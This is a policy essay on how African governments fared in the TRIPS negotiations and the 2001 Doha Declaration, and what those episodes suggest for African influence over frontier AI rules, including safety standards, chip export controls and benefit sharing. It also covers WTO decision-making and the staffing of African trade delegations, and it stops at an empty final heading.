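# What Intellectual Property Treaty Negotiations Teach About African Influence on Frontier AI Rules

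## TRIPS, the Doha Declaration and the AI rules at issue

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is a 1994 treaty that sets minimum standards for patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights. It binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers world trade rules. African governments had almost no influence on the treaty's text. But in November 2001, at a WTO ministerial conference in Doha, Qatar, they led the coalition that won the Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health (the Doha Declaration), which confirmed that governments may override drug patents to protect health. Governments are now writing rules for the most capable AI models, and African states again own little of the technology. The two earlier negotiations are evidence of what poorer states can win in such talks, and how.

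### What a patent is and what TRIPS requires

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time. It does not give its owner permission to sell the invention. A patented medicine must still pass the usual testing and approval before it reaches patients, according to the WTO fact sheet *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006). A patent also applies only in the country that granted it, so a company that wants protection in Kenya and Egypt needs a patent in each. The usual argument for patents is that drugs cost a great deal to develop and little to copy, so few companies would pay for the research if rivals could copy the result at once. The drawback is that one seller controls the market until the patent expires.

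Before TRIPS, governments decided what could be patented and for how long. When the talks began, more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines, and some patents elsewhere lasted only five or seven years. TRIPS removed most of that choice. Article 27 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), the current text, requires patents "in all fields of technology", for both products and processes, if the invention is new, involves an inventive step and has an industrial use. Article 33 sets a minimum term of 20 years from the date of filing. A government can no longer exclude medicines as a class or give weaker rights to imported products than to local ones.

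TRIPS gave poorer countries extra time to comply. Developing countries had until 2000 to apply most of the agreement, and until 2005 to grant product patents in fields where they had granted none before. Least developed countries, those on the United Nations list of the poorest and most vulnerable states, had until 2006. WTO members have since extended the 2006 deadline several times, and for medicines it now runs to 2033.

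Enforcement set TRIPS apart from older intellectual property treaties. Article 64 lets a government that believes another has broken the agreement bring a case in the WTO's dispute settlement system. The WHO's *Globalization, TRIPS and access to pharmaceuticals* explains that sanctions follow only if the losing country still does not comply after the case has ended. Under certain conditions, the winner may then raise tariffs on goods that have nothing to do with patents, so a country that depends on exporting clothing or fruit has a reason to follow the patent rules even if it has no inventors to protect. The threat is weaker today than it was in 2001 because the WTO's Appellate Body has no members left, which means a losing government can stall a case by appealing.

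### Compulsory licences and parallel imports

TRIPS leaves governments some discretion through what negotiators call the TRIPS flexibilities. Two of them matter most for medicines, and an example with invented prices shows how they differ. Suppose a company holds a patent on an AIDS drug in Kenya and charges $1,000 a year per patient there, but sells the same pills in Egypt for $600. A generic manufacturer, which makes unbranded copies, could produce the drug for $200.

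If Kenya's government allows a Kenyan factory to make the copy without the company's consent, it has issued a compulsory licence. The company keeps its patent, can still sell its own pills, and receives "adequate remuneration" under Article 31, in practice a royalty. The factory must normally have tried first to get a voluntary licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government can waive this requirement in a national emergency or another case of extreme urgency, or when the drug is for public non-commercial use, such as supply to state hospitals. A court or another independent authority must be able to review the decision. TRIPS contains no exhaustive list of reasons for issuing a licence, so before 2001 governments were unsure how freely they could issue one.

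In a parallel import, a Kenyan wholesaler buys the company's own pills in Egypt for $600 and ships them to Kenya, where they undercut the $1,000 price. This relies on the legal idea of "exhaustion", which means that once the company has sold a batch of pills, it has used up its right to control what happens to that batch. Article 6 keeps exhaustion out of WTO disputes unless a country discriminates between trading partners, so each government can decide whether to allow parallel imports. The saving is smaller than under a compulsory licence because the wholesaler can never pay less than the company's lowest price.

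The government of a country with no drug factory can issue a compulsory licence, but nobody there can use it. A factory abroad could help, but Article 31(f) requires goods made under a compulsory licence to go "predominantly" to the home market of the country that issued the licence. The countries with the least industry therefore had a right they could hardly use. The Doha Declaration left this problem open in its sixth paragraph, and the solution WTO members agreed in 2003 is called the Paragraph 6 system.

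### From the Uruguay Round to the import mechanism

The main dates are these:

- **1986–1994:** Governments negotiate the Uruguay Round, a set of trade talks that covers farm goods, textiles and services as well as intellectual property. It produces both TRIPS and the WTO.
- **1 January 1995:** TRIPS takes effect.
- **14 November 2001:** Trade ministers adopt the Doha Declaration.
- **30 August 2003:** WTO members agree on the import mechanism for countries that cannot make their own medicines. They vote no money for it and build no factories; the decision only waives certain TRIPS duties. It became a permanent part of the agreement, Article 31*bis*, in January 2017.

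In the seven-paragraph Doha Declaration, formally the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), ministers agreed that TRIPS "does not and should not" stop governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that each member may decide on what grounds to grant compulsory licences and what counts as a national emergency, and they named HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as crises that can qualify. They also postponed least developed countries' duty to protect drug patents until 2016, the first of the extensions for medicines.

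African governments had little say in the making of TRIPS, but seven years later they led the effort to settle its meaning. The Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025) traces the demand to political pressure on South Africa over its lawful use of TRIPS flexibilities, which led the African Group, made up of the WTO's African members, to ask for a clarification. The WTO fact sheet gives the group a less prominent role, listing it "among the members pushing for clarification". The two accounts are compatible, because the African Group could lead the effort while other members, including Brazil and India, also pressed hard for it.

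Some of the contrast may have little to do with African diplomacy. TRIPS created new duties worth a great deal to drug, software and film companies. The Doha Declaration only interpreted existing duties, and ministers took care to repeat their commitment to TRIPS in the same paragraph that affirmed the right to protect health, so opponents had less to concede. The 2001 declaration also depended on clauses already in TRIPS, which it clarified. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2003) noted that developing countries had secured provisions in the original agreement on compulsory licences, parallel imports, limited exceptions and longer deadlines.

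### How the WTO decides

The WTO has 166 members and normally decides by consensus, which means that no member present at the meeting formally objects (Naidu, 2026, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*). Silence therefore counts as consent. If consensus fails, the founding treaty allows a vote with one vote per member, but in practice governments avoid voting.

On paper this gives Lesotho the same power to block a decision as the United States, though the American use of that power in the medicines talks is better known. In December 2002 the United States blocked a compromise on compulsory licences that all other members had accepted, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2006), and the import mechanism was delayed until August 2003. A small country can do the same only if it has a delegate at the meeting, understands what the text would do, and can bear the displeasure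 of larger trading partners.

African governments still value the consensus rule highly. Several WTO members, including the United States, the European Union and Argentina, have proposed ways to bring agreements among only some members into the WTO system without everyone's consent. The African Group, the group of least developed countries and Congo have each filed papers defending consensus. Their legal position is strong because, by Naidu's analysis, an amendment to the rule takes effect only if every member accepts it.

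The Uruguay Round combined consensus with the "single undertaking", under which nothing was final until governments had agreed on everything, and each government then had to accept the whole package or none of it. A country could not take the better access for its farm goods and textiles and decline TRIPS. This made a veto harder to use, because a government that disliked the patent chapter had to weigh it against everything else in the deal, including membership of the new World Trade Organization. For most African states, staying out was not a serious option. In 2001 the need for consensus worked partly in their favour, because rich countries wanted to open a new trade round and needed every member's consent.

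### Frontier AI and three kinds of rule

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, as distinct from systems built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A model soon loses frontier status as more capable ones are released. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier models. African governments have an interest in three kinds of rule that affect these models.

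An AI safety standard is a stated requirement or test method for judging whether a system's risks are acceptable. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The act binds any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, but the code of practice that spells out how to comply is voluntary. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how such EU rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels Effect". Binding international law on AI is scarcer. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and it binds the states that ratify it. Okolo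 and Raji found that five Latin American countries took part in the drafting, but that no African country had signed by July 2025.

Rules on compute govern the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the controls repeatedly. They bind companies under American law and cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The controls are not based on a treaty, so Washington can tighten or relax them without other countries' consent.

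Benefit sharing means that those who profit from a resource pass on money, access, technology or skills to others. For AI it exists mostly as a demand. An African example is the proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which accompanied the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025. The fund is meant to reduce the risk of investing in young companies and to build infrastructure. Neither the declaration nor the proposal is binding, so neither obliges foreign AI companies to contribute. TRIPS offers a firmer model on paper. Under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies to transfer technology to least developed countries. But the article sets no amount, so even a binding promise can leave the giver a great deal of discretion.

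In these examples, the rules with the most force are domestic laws made in Brussels and Washington, which no African government can block by withholding consensus. African states made any gains at the WTO in an organisation that needed their formal agreement. The choice of forum is therefore more open for AI than it was for patents, and the UN bodies that now discuss AI are only some of the possible forums.

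### Who negotiates for Africa

No single delegation represents Africa. The African Union has 55 member states and can adopt common positions, but it is not a member of the WTO, where each government negotiates for itself. "African Group" means the African members of a given body, so its membership varies. The group at the UN has 54 states, one fewer than the African Union, because the Sahrawi Republic is not a UN member. The group at the WTO is smaller still because some African countries, such as Algeria, have never joined the WTO.

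The African Union's main text on AI is its Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could become the basis for a binding regional instrument. The risks it lists include electronic waste, pressure on water supplies from data centres, and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity, which frontier safety debates seldom put first. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, values the strategy for letting governments settle shared priorities before international talks reach their final stages. That is plausible, but the strategy is too broad to guide negotiators on what to concede.

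Least developed countries form a separate group at the WTO. Most are African, but the group also includes Asian states such as Cambodia, and its interests do not always match those of the larger African economies. In the medicines talks, for example, South Africa had to grant drug patents and wanted to be sure it could lawfully get around them. Least developed countries could postpone granting such patents but had trouble finding a factory to supply them.

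AI divides governments along similar lines. By July 2025, 13 African countries had national AI strategies or draft policies, by Okolo and Raji's count, and Nigeria and Kenya had bills before parliament. Egypt adheres to the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The Africa Declaration has the support of 49 of the African Union's 55 members. In low-income countries worldwide, only 27% of people use the internet. A government that hopes to host data centres will care most about access to advanced chips, while one whose citizens are largely offline has more reason to ask for cables, electricity and training. Both can sign a declaration calling for inclusive AI, but they may disagree once they have to rank their demands in a negotiation.

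## Getting in before the text is drafted: TRIPS, 1986–1994

Ministers signed TRIPS in April 1994, but negotiators had nearly finished the text by December 1990, according to Jayashree Watal, who negotiated patents for India and later worked at the WTO's secretariat. In *WTO TRIPS Agreement*, Watal (2025) recalls that much of the drafting took place in 1989 and 1990, with some crucial changes in 1991 and minor ones in 1993. A government that wanted to shape the treaty therefore needed its own proposals by about 1989. Until then, most developing countries had believed the talks were about counterfeit goods, such as fake jeans and handbags.

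### From WIPO to the trade talks

The main patent treaty before TRIPS was the Paris Convention of 1883, administered by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. The convention let governments refuse patents on medicines, as half of its members still did in 1988 by WIPO's count. Developing countries, two-thirds of the members by the mid-1980s, wanted it looser still. They pressed for exclusive compulsory licences, which would let a government give a local firm the sole right to use a patent, excluding even its owner. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004) describes how the United States came to the first revision conference in February 1980 hoping for stricter rules and had to defend the existing ones, almost alone. Canada, Australia, Spain and several other richer countries favoured more room for compulsory licences. *Wiggle Rooms* (Singh,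 2003) reports that the revision nearly passed before sessions in Nairobi in 1981 and Geneva in 1982 broke down.

American drug companies concluded that WIPO would never give them the standards they wanted. Watal surmises that rich governments were also alarmed, because each country at WIPO had one vote. Developing countries were less alarmed, and they built no coalition to match the one that industry was assembling. Singh quotes an earlier judgement by Watal that support from richer members may have lulled them into "a certain complacency".

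The United States took intellectual property to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Moving a negotiation to a more favorable body is known as forum shifting. Drahos (2001) notes in *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights* that no country had more influence at GATT than the United States. Industry also wanted to use GATT's dispute procedure to enforce the new rules.

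The United States at first had a narrow aim, a code against counterfeits that clothing and luxury brands, led by Levi Strauss, had sought since 1978. Developing countries opposed the code at a GATT ministerial meeting in 1982, and other rich countries gave it little support. By Singh's account, US trade officials still wanted little more than this in April 1986. But that March, the heads of Pfizer and IBM had formed the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of 13 American companies according to Singh and 12 according to *Private Power, Public Law* (Sell 2003). The US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, told industry that other rich governments felt no pressure from their own companies. The committee sent delegations to Europe in June and to Japan in August to create that pressure.

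### An ambiguous mandate

Trade ministers launched the Uruguay Round at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986. Their declaration had three paragraphs on intellectual property. In the first, they agreed to clarify GATT's provisions and "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". The second concerned counterfeit goods, and the third protected work under way at WIPO. Rich countries treated the first paragraph as permission to negotiate on every kind of intellectual property, while developing countries relied on the other two. At one early meeting, according to GATT's minutes, some delegations objected that intellectual property as such lay outside the organisation's jurisdiction.

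At Punta del Este, the countries most hostile to the new subjects had fought hardest over services, such as banking and telecommunications, rather than intellectual property. India's priority was to keep services out of GATT. Drahos names ten governments as the most active opponents of the American plan for intellectual property: India, Brazil, Argentina, Cuba, Egypt, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Yugoslavia. Three of the ten were African, but the opposition spent two years disputing the mandate. *Coalitions in the Uruguay Round* (October 1988) found that developing countries' coalitions had so far mostly tried to influence the agenda and make joint proposals, and had traded few concessions.

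The negotiating group first met on 25 March 1987, according to the index of released documents in IP Mall's *TRIPS History*. By November the United States, Switzerland, Japan and the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had made clear they wanted rules on nearly all intellectual property, from patents and copyright to trade secrets. Mike Kirk, an American negotiator, later compared this period to a "Kabuki dance" in which one side offered principles and the other mostly ignored them. The legal objection had some basis in the declaration, but ministers could agree to widen the mandate at any time. They did so in April 1989, accepting that the talks would cover "adequate standards and principles" of protection as well as the settlement of disputes.

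### The industry text of June 1988

Ten months earlier, on 14 June 1988, the American committee and its European and Japanese counterparts had published a draft of almost 100 pages, the *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property*. The American committee had spent nearly two years on it. Every six to nine months it met 30 to 40 industry associations to go through the latest version, and it worked closely with the US government's TRIPS negotiator. The companies also made concessions to one another. American drug makers did not want to compromise on compulsory licences, but they softened their position to keep the support of the Europeans and Japanese.

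Under the industry text, governments would grant patents on products and processes "without discrimination as to subject matter", which is close to what Article 27 of TRIPS now requires. They would also protect software by copyright, which only 20 countries then did. Watal considers the text very close to the final treaty, and Singh writes that TRIPS reflects it to a great extent. Governments went further than the companies had planned by making TRIPS a condition of WTO membership through the single undertaking. Drahos and Braithwaite explain that industry had expected a code that only willing states would join at first.

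The companies had written principles because American, European and Japanese laws differed too much to harmonise in detail. Lars Anell, the Swedish ambassador who chaired the negotiating group, likewise told delegates not to object that their national law ruled out a proposal. This kept the talks moving, but it also took away the simplest defence of countries that did not grant drug patents.

The industry text's sponsors released it publicly in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo, and developing countries criticised it. Lack of information therefore cannot fully explain why these countries had no common draft of their own for almost two more years.

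### Trade threats and the offer of market access

Section 301 of the US Trade Act lets the American government raise tariffs on countries whose trade practices it considers unfair. Congress extended the law to intellectual property in 1984. In 1988 Congress added "Special 301", which requires the US Trade Representative to list countries that inadequately protect Americans' intellectual property. The mildest category is the watch list, followed by the priority watch list. Countries in the most serious category, "priority foreign country", face an investigation and possible sanctions.

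Five of the ten hard-line governments appeared on the lists in 1989, with India and Brazil on the priority watch list and Argentina, Egypt and Yugoslavia on the watch list. The American action plans for these governments included "constructive participation" in the multilateral talks, which openly tied the listings to TRIPS.

Actual sanctions were rare. Drahos and Braithwaite count 11 Section 301 actions over intellectual property between 1985 and 1994, against seven countries, and only one led to punitive tariffs. In October 1988 the United States imposed tariff increases of $39 million on Brazilian paper, medicines and electronics because Brazil granted no patents on drugs. Almost a quarter of Brazil's trade was with the United States. Brazil challenged the tariffs at GATT, but in June 1990 the Brazilian president promised the patent law that the United States wanted, and the United States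 lifted the tariffs on 2 July.

Rich countries could also offer two things developing countries wanted, lower tariffs on farm goods and an end to the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, a system of quotas on their textile exports. Because the Uruguay Round was a single package, developing countries could expect little on either without an agreement on intellectual property. This mattered in Africa because, as Watal recalls, governments there cared more about markets for their exports than about patents.

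Scholars disagree about whether the exchange was worth it. Drahos and Braithwaite think the farm agreement gave developing countries far less than TRIPS gave the United States and Europe. The political scientist Gilbert Winham, whom Singh quotes, judged that developing countries lost on intellectual property but gained on farm goods and textiles, and called the whole package "an acceptable outcome". Northern negotiators also suggested that a multilateral agreement might restrain Section 301. The United States kept using Section 301 after the WTO opened, and later sought stricter patent rules in bilateral deals.

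### India's timetable

India's government began to analyse intellectual property seriously as a trade matter in May 1989, after the United States had put India on the Special 301 list. The government then took Watal off every other subject. A year later, 14 developing countries submitted a common paper. Four were African (Egypt, Nigeria, Tanzania and Zimbabwe), three were Asian (China, India and Pakistan), and seven were Latin American, including Brazil, Argentina and Chile. The UN Conference on Trade and Development helped the group write the paper, mainly through one expert in international law.

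| Event | Date | Months before December 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies form the Intellectual Property Committee | March 1986 | 57 |
| The negotiating group first meets | March 1987 | 45 |
| Industry publishes its text | June 1988 | 30 |
| India begins serious analysis | May 1989 | 19 |
| Fourteen developing countries table their paper | May 1990 | 7 |

GATT's *Meeting of Negotiating Group of 14-16 May 1990* (1990) records that delegates discussed the paper together with new drafts from the United States, Switzerland and Japan, so it had not missed a formal deadline. But those three governments had been working from detailed positions for more than two years. Watal writes that the 14 countries' paper was more general and that its sponsors did not defend it very effectively once the discussion became technical. The sponsors were also not fully united. Chile submitted a separate paper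 to explain the basis of its support, and Singh reports that Latin American governments held back because they did not want to look like hardliners.

Even so, Singh credits the paper with minor gains. It provided a basis for Articles 7 and 8, on the objectives and principles of TRIPS, and for Article 40, on anti-competitive practices. These articles help governments argue for a generous reading of the other rules, but they do not remove the duty to grant patents.

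### The 10+10 group

Negotiators drafted the text in informal, unrecorded meetings. Watal describes a "10+10" group of the "most interested participants", ten developed countries and ten developing ones, which met in a small room in Geneva. All ten developing members came from Asia and Latin America. The four African sponsors of the common paper were therefore not in the group that merged it with the rich countries' drafts. Watal attributes Africa's absence to small delegations and different priorities. South Africa considered itself a developed country at the time and was under anti-apartheid sanctions.

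The poorest states did obtain concessions without helping to draft the text. Negotiators treated least developed countries as a special case from the start, giving them longer deadlines and promising technology transfer in Article 66.2. These countries could meet their obligations later, but they had no say over what those obligations would be.

Several smaller groups had more power than the 10+10. Drahos places the United States and Europe at the centre, followed by Japan and then Canada. These four, known as the Quad, consulted other rich countries before dealing with the 10+10. The full negotiating group, in which about 40 countries were active, came last. The Americans and Europeans could move among all the important groups, so they knew better than anyone else what the others would accept.

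By the summer of 1990 the 10+10 had turned five drafts into a composite text of about 100 pages, but formally much remained open. In GATT's *Meeting of the Negotiating Group of 1 November 1990* (1990), Anell noted that there were still two basic approaches to the agreement's structure and content. Singh adds that in December no government had committed itself to the text, and that the length of patents and the transition periods were undecided. Watal nonetheless describes the text as almost final, and later events mostly support that description. With European help, developing countries won transition periods in 1991. In 1993, with Canada's help, India secured a five-year delay before governments could bring certain kinds of complaint. But Andean countries won no changes when they tried to reopen a point on authors' rights that negotiators had already settled.

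### India and Article 31

By 1990 Indian officials could see that India would have to grant patents on medicines, not just on the processes for making them. This threatened India's drug industry, which had grown by copying medicines patented abroad. The officials tried to keep the power to issue compulsory licences, which the United States wanted to allow only on very narrow grounds.

Around October 1990, Watal sought an alliance with other Commonwealth countries whose patent laws, like India's, derived from British law. The effort collapsed quickly when the United States and others pressured Australia and other possible members. Governments in Southeast Asia and Latin America were also wary of angering the United States by siding with India.

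India then proposed merging the draft's article on compulsory licences with its article on government use, in which a state uses a patent for its own purposes without the owner's consent. The same conditions would apply to both, and governments would remain free to choose their grounds. Any limit on the grounds for a compulsory licence would then have limited government use as well, which presumably made such limits less attractive to rich countries. The European Community, Canada and Japan supported the proposal, leaving the United States alone in the Quad. The resulting Article 31 leaves the grounds open.

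India did not create this division. Canada had its own compulsory licensing procedures, and American drug companies had already made concessions to the Europeans and Japanese on the subject in 1988. Watal contributed wording that three of the four most powerful participants preferred to the American version. This account comes mainly from Watal, who is describing a personal success, and Singh relies on Watal's earlier work for the same episode. But the text of Article 31 is consistent with the account. India still had to accept patents on medicines, and the conditions in Article 31 included the limit on exports that later caused difficulty for countries without drug factories.

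### Coercion or negotiation

Drahos and Braithwaite argue that American trade power crushed developing countries' resistance. In their account, more than 100 governments signed because they were excluded from the drafting, poorly understood what TRIPS would cost, and feared sanctions. They draw on interviews with negotiators, officials and company staff, and on trade records and industry documents. This evidence clearly shows that Washington singled out the leading opponents. It is weaker on how governments would have acted without the threats, since many of them also wanted the farm and textile deals.

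Sell accepts that American institutions became "vehicles for economic coercion", but argues that power and resources alone did not decide the outcome. As evidence, Sell compares two campaigns that Pfizer led in the same round with the same government's support, one for rules on intellectual property and the other for rules on foreign investment. The investment agreement disappointed the companies. Sell thinks organisation may explain part of the difference, because the Intellectual Property Committee was a small group of chief executives that bypassed the usual trade associations and gave governments a concrete proposal.

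Singh similarly compares the talks on services and intellectual property to find out when developing countries did better. They had opposed talks on services even more strongly than talks on intellectual property, yet the services agreement largely lets each government choose which sectors to open. Rich countries were divided on services. France wanted to protect film and television, American shipping companies opposed competition, and the main American services lobby eventually denounced the draft. A group of moderate countries led by Switzerland and Colombia had brokered a compromise before the round began, and developing countries then contributed technical papers to a working group that met 27 times by January 1990. On intellectual property, by contrast, the rich countries grew more united while their opponents disputed the agenda, which Singh calls the "delayed agenda effect".

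Singh's comparison covers only two cases and draws on published histories and some interviews. Singh says the effect needs further testing. It is doubtful that developing countries could have prevented the larger agreement by accepting a code on counterfeit goods in 1982, as the comparison implies they might have. Pfizer was already campaigning for stronger drug patents that year, and such a code would not have satisfied it.

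Many of the negotiators whose recollections appear in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) reject the idea that companies simply dictated the treaty. In a review that year, *How ‘Dialogue Of The Deaf’ Produced A Sound Tool For Policy-Making*, Ungphakorn wrote that the memoirs challenge the idea of a "Grand Plan" by major powers and multinationals. The contributors know things about the informal meetings that no document records. But they also had a part in the result, and readers can learn little from their accounts about how the talks looked to governments outside the room.

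Coercion explains well why Brazil and India stopped blocking TRIPS, while Singh's account better explains why some clauses turned out more favourably than others. Both explanations apply to the dispute over Article 31, where American pressure broke the Commonwealth alliance but could not keep the Quad united. A small delegation can do little about a trade threat, but it has a better chance of influencing a clause on which the rich countries disagree if it has a proposal ready and someone present to make it.

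### Warning signs for a delegate

Small groups and chairmen's drafts are normal in large negotiations, and neither proves that anyone intends to exclude a country. The TRIPS talks suggest several signs, roughly in the order in which they appeared, that the real drafting is taking place elsewhere:

- Governments begin to adopt the position of their industries. In early 1987 the European Commission favoured a modest agreement centred on counterfeiting. That May the European employers' federation called this too narrow, and within months the Community's negotiators had taken up the federation's view. For AI safety standards, a delegate would need to watch companies and technical committees as well as other diplomats.
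- Bilateral demands match the multilateral draft. Observers often describe the agreement that South Korea reached with the United States in 1986 as a model for TRIPS. A former American negotiator told Drahos that each such deal brought a country closer, so that accepting TRIPS "was no big deal".
- One side supplies most of the paper. Between 1987 and 1990 the negotiating group received 97 working documents from governments, international organisations and the GATT secretariat. Developing countries wrote 19 of them.
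- Allies stop turning up or stop arguing. India missed an important informal meeting of developing countries in April 1989. In 1990 a Brazilian negotiator told an Indian colleague, "I am only here to observe".
- The meetings shrink. The 10+10 sometimes became 5+5 or 3+3, and developing countries' negotiators started to call the small consultations in GATT's "Green Room" the "Black Room".
- The chairman circulates a text on his own responsibility. Anell did so on 25 October 1990, after two weeks of consultations, and again on 22 November, when he told the group that he would forward the new version to the committee overseeing the whole round, as GATT's *Meeting of the Negotiating Group of 22 November 1990* (1990) records. The ministerial meeting in Brussels opened 11 days later, which left a delegation seeing the text for the first time little chance to consult its capital and find allies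 for a change.

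## Staffing a delegation that can handle technical text

Governments and aid agencies often describe the weakness of African trade delegations as a "capacity gap". The phrase covers four separate shortages: negotiators in Geneva (where the WTO is based), technical experts in the capital, instructions from home, and independent advice. Since 1995 African governments have made the most progress on the shortage of negotiators, which is also the easiest to count.

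### Negotiators in Geneva

Apecu found in *The Level of African Engagement at the World Trade Organization* that when the WTO opened in 1995, only about half of its 33 African members had a mission in Geneva, a permanent office for dealing with the international organisations there. The share had risen to 68% by 2001, the year of the Doha Declaration, and to 92.8% by 2010, when three of 42 members had none. The missions grew much less, from an average of three delegates in 1995 to four in 2010. In 1995, the average was six for countries in Asia and the Pacific and ten for those in North America.

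UNCTAD, the UN Conference on Trade and Development, counted the names in the WTO's telephone directory. In 2006, six of the 41 African members had no mission, and the other 35 had 178 people in total, or about five each. That average is slightly higher than Apecu's because UNCTAD counted everyone listed, while Apecu's figure for 2010 covers only delegates who worked on WTO matters.

Most African missions in Geneva deal with other bodies as well as the WTO, such as the World Health Organization and WIPO. UNCTAD assumed that staff in these general missions spend a third of their time on the WTO, and admitted that the fraction was arbitrary. By this estimate, the 41 African members together had the equivalent of about 66 full-time WTO negotiators, while the United States alone had 16. African countries made up more than a quarter of the WTO's membership but had only 15% of the negotiators in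 Geneva.

Least developed countries added trade negotiators in Geneva, but so did other countries, so their share stayed roughly the same, at 7.7% in 1982 and 7.3% in 2006. By the WTO's count, diplomatic staff there from all countries grew more than fivefold between 1982 and 2012.

Mission sizes also varied widely around the averages. Lee's *African agency in global trade governance* reports, based on the WTO's staff directories, that the missions of Kenya and Burkina Faso each grew from four people in 2006 to eleven in 2009. Cape Verde, Namibia and Tunisia had one representative each. Some governments had moved staff to Geneva from their capitals or from Brussels, which strengthened them at the WTO but left fewer people for talks with the European Union.

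No African mission could attend every meeting, so governments have to choose. Apecu puts the number of meetings in 2009 at 147 a week, or about 37 for each delegate in an average African mission. *Africa in the World Trade Organization* (Van der Ven and Luke, 2023) reports high African attendance at the General Council, the Committee on Trade and Development and the council that oversees TRIPS. Attendance is low in most other bodies, including those on food safety and technical standards, even though these directly affect African exports. African delegates also seldom chair meetings. They held 78 of the 529 chairmanships of regular WTO bodies between 1995 and 2010, and six of the 99 in the Doha Round's negotiating groups.

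### Experts and instructions at home

Much of a delegation's strength can come from staff outside Geneva, as the American case shows. The Office of the US Trade Representative had only 212 employees in 2005, but it could also draw on the US International Trade Commission, which had 369. Before every trade negotiation, the Commission prepares a confidential report on the products most likely to gain or lose. An African delegate without such a report can still object to a text, but will struggle to judge which change would be worth a concession.

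Apecu surveyed African missions and found that they received little support from their capitals and that ministries at home often failed to coordinate. Many missions had no lawyer dedicated to WTO work. Some governments saw the WTO as a matter for commercial experts, others lacked the money, and most rarely litigated there. Only four African countries had been parties to a WTO dispute by March 2025, according to Kugler's *Africa and the Great Power Competition at the World Trade Organization* (2025). Delegates took part more when their capitals sent clear instructions based on domestic law.

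Michalopoulos's *Developing countries' participation in the World Trade Organization*, using data for mid-1997, had similarly concluded that weak institutions at home were the main constraint on developing countries in general. The problem has lasted. African ambassadors told van der Ven and Luke that they lacked guidance on subjects outside the trade ministry's control, such as digital trade and plastic pollution. AI is likely to cause the same difficulty, because communications or technology ministries often run national AI policy while diplomats from another ministry attend the talks.

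### Advice that helps and advice that steers

A government without its own experts can get outside help. TRIPS requires developed countries to provide technical assistance to poorer ones on mutually agreed terms, and WIPO has advised African governments since the 1970s. Such help can save a small ministry years of work, but it can also lead the ministry to accept obligations it could have avoided, as happened in francophone Africa.

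Seventeen mostly francophone states belong to the African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French initials). Its founding treaty, the Bangui Agreement, serves as every member's patent law, so a single patent is valid in all of them and no parliament has to pass its own law. In 1999 the members revised the agreement to comply with TRIPS. Denis Ekani, a former head of OAPI, wrote the text, working with OAPI's secretariat, WIPO, the French patent office and UPOV, an organisation that promotes plant breeders' rights. The French office also hired a consultant to help draft it.

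The result was stricter than TRIPS in several respects:

- Medicines received patent protection in every member state. Thirteen of the 17 are least developed countries, which TRIPS did not yet oblige to grant it.
- A company seeking a compulsory licence had to go through a civil court. TRIPS would have allowed a simpler administrative procedure.
- Members had to protect new plant varieties on UPOV's model, although TRIPS lets governments design their own system.
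- Members had to join a list of other treaties, 11 of them added in the revision. TRIPS contains no such duty.

The researcher Carolyn Deere found that the governments never formally negotiated the draft with one another and that their parliaments never debated it in substance. Officials treated the revision as a technical matter. The few specialists in national patent offices had mostly trained with WIPO, the French office or Western universities. They tended to ask whether a rule complied with TRIPS rather than whether TRIPS required it.

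A comparison with ARIPO, the English-speaking countries' organisation, suggests that OAPI's structure did as much damage as its foreign advisers, because one mistake in the common text became law in every member state. ARIPO also depended heavily on WIPO, but its members can decide which of its protocols to sign. OAPI's uniform text was bound to limit each member's choices, and its predecessor had copied French law in 1962, long before TRIPS.

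The African Union's predecessor resisted similar advice. It had prepared a model law that put farmers' and local communities' rights alongside those of commercial plant breeders. UPOV replied with a ten-page critique that reworked more than 30 articles and recommended making farmers' rights subordinate. The African Union kept its own text, but OAPI, ARIPO and many governments ignored the model law when they wrote their rules on plants. Independent continental drafting had little effect without national officials who were ready to use it.

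Before Doha, the African Group at the WTO had another kind of adviser, including the South Centre (an organisation of developing countries), the Quaker United Nations Office in Geneva and sympathetic academics. Lee's interviews from 2010 and 2011 describe how such help worked later in the Doha Round. Officials from African missions typically asked these organisations for information first, then for help with their written proposals. One official said that Oxfam had helped draft proposals on TRIPS and that UNCTAD had helped on agriculture. Staff of non-governmental organisations said that one of their colleagues had written the proposal on cotton subsidies that Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali made in 2003.

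These advisers shared the governments' aims far more than the French patent office did, but they too were doing work the governments could not do themselves. Some African ambassadors acknowledged to van der Ven and Luke that they relied too much on a few friendly think tanks in Geneva. A practical safeguard is to have at least one official who can explain, without an adviser present, what each clause would oblige the country to do.

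### Does capacity decide outcomes?

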